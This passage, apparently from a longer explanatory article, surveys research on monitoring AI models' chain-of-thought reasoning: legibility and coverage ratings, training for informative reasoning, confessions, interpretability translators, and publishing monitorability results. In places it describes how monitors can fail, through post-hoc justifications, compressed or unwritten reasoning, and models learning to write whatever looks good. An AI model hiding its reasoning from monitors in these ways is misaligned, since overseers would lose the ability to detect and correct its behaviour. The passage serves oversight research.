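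Researchers checked the tests on models they had deliberately trained to have each fault. The tests are well suited to internalized reasoning, but they might not catch the biased contract decision, because the model needs its arithmetic there and removing it would change the answer.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rate written reasoning on legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer). Any capable model can do the rating, so developers could easily track both measures from one version to the next. AISI's findings on Astra's compressed style suggest that legibility is worth tracking.

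### Training models to show more

Developers could also train models to write more informative reasoning. Usman Anwar, Tim Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of doing this. One rewards the model when a monitor that reads its reasoning judges its behaviour correctly. The other needs no labelled examples of bad behaviour, and rewards reasoning that makes the answer easier to predict. If someone who has seen only the question gives the model's eventual answer a probability of 0.5, and someone who has also read the reasoning gives it 0.9, then the reasoning has supplied this much information:

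log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits

Empty or irrelevant text would give a monitor no information about the answer. Both methods made monitors more accurate in the researchers' tests. But Anwar and colleagues prove that such information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. A justification invented after the fact can also make an answer easy to predict.

Many researchers are wary of rewarding or penalising written reasoning at all, because a model may learn to write whatever looks good. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, notes in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that supervising a model's reasoning step by step might make the model safer but the text less trustworthy, and accepts that such supervision could still be the right choice.

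Another approach is to train a model to report its own misbehaviour afterwards, in what researchers call a confession. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on discussions among 25 experts about how oversight might change. Most methods of this kind were at an early stage, but many of the experts thought that with enough work they could become central as written reasoning became less informative. But a model, like a person using a practised skill, may be unable to say how it reached an answer.

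### Reading the activity directly

Anthropic is putting more effort into reading what happens inside its models. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced that the company's interpretability team, which studies how models work, would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team had found it very hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely. It was making better progress at translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on this in its products. Lindsey wrote that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

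Translation could make up for some of what a probe lacks, because it doesn't require someone to decide in advance what to look for. But a translation could be fluent and wrong. It is another model's description of the calculation, whereas a chain of thought is part of the calculation itself, at least on hard tasks. In Ferreira and colleagues' small experiment, turning vectors into words helped considerably in mathematics but hardly at all on everyday questions.

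### Publishing the results

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results with each new model and to consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version if monitorability fell during training. Under their proposal, a developer that chose an architecture without readable reasoning would explain the decision publicly.

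OpenAI published its results for Astra, including the unflattering ones, and let AISI report its own, so people outside the company could argue about the decision. The figures on unwritten reasoning that draganover wants every leading company to publish would be most useful if companies used the same tests, since AISI's and OpenAI's results for control over reasoning already differ too much to compare directly.

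OpenAI has said it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to situations they weren't trained on. The system card doesn't specify the limit.
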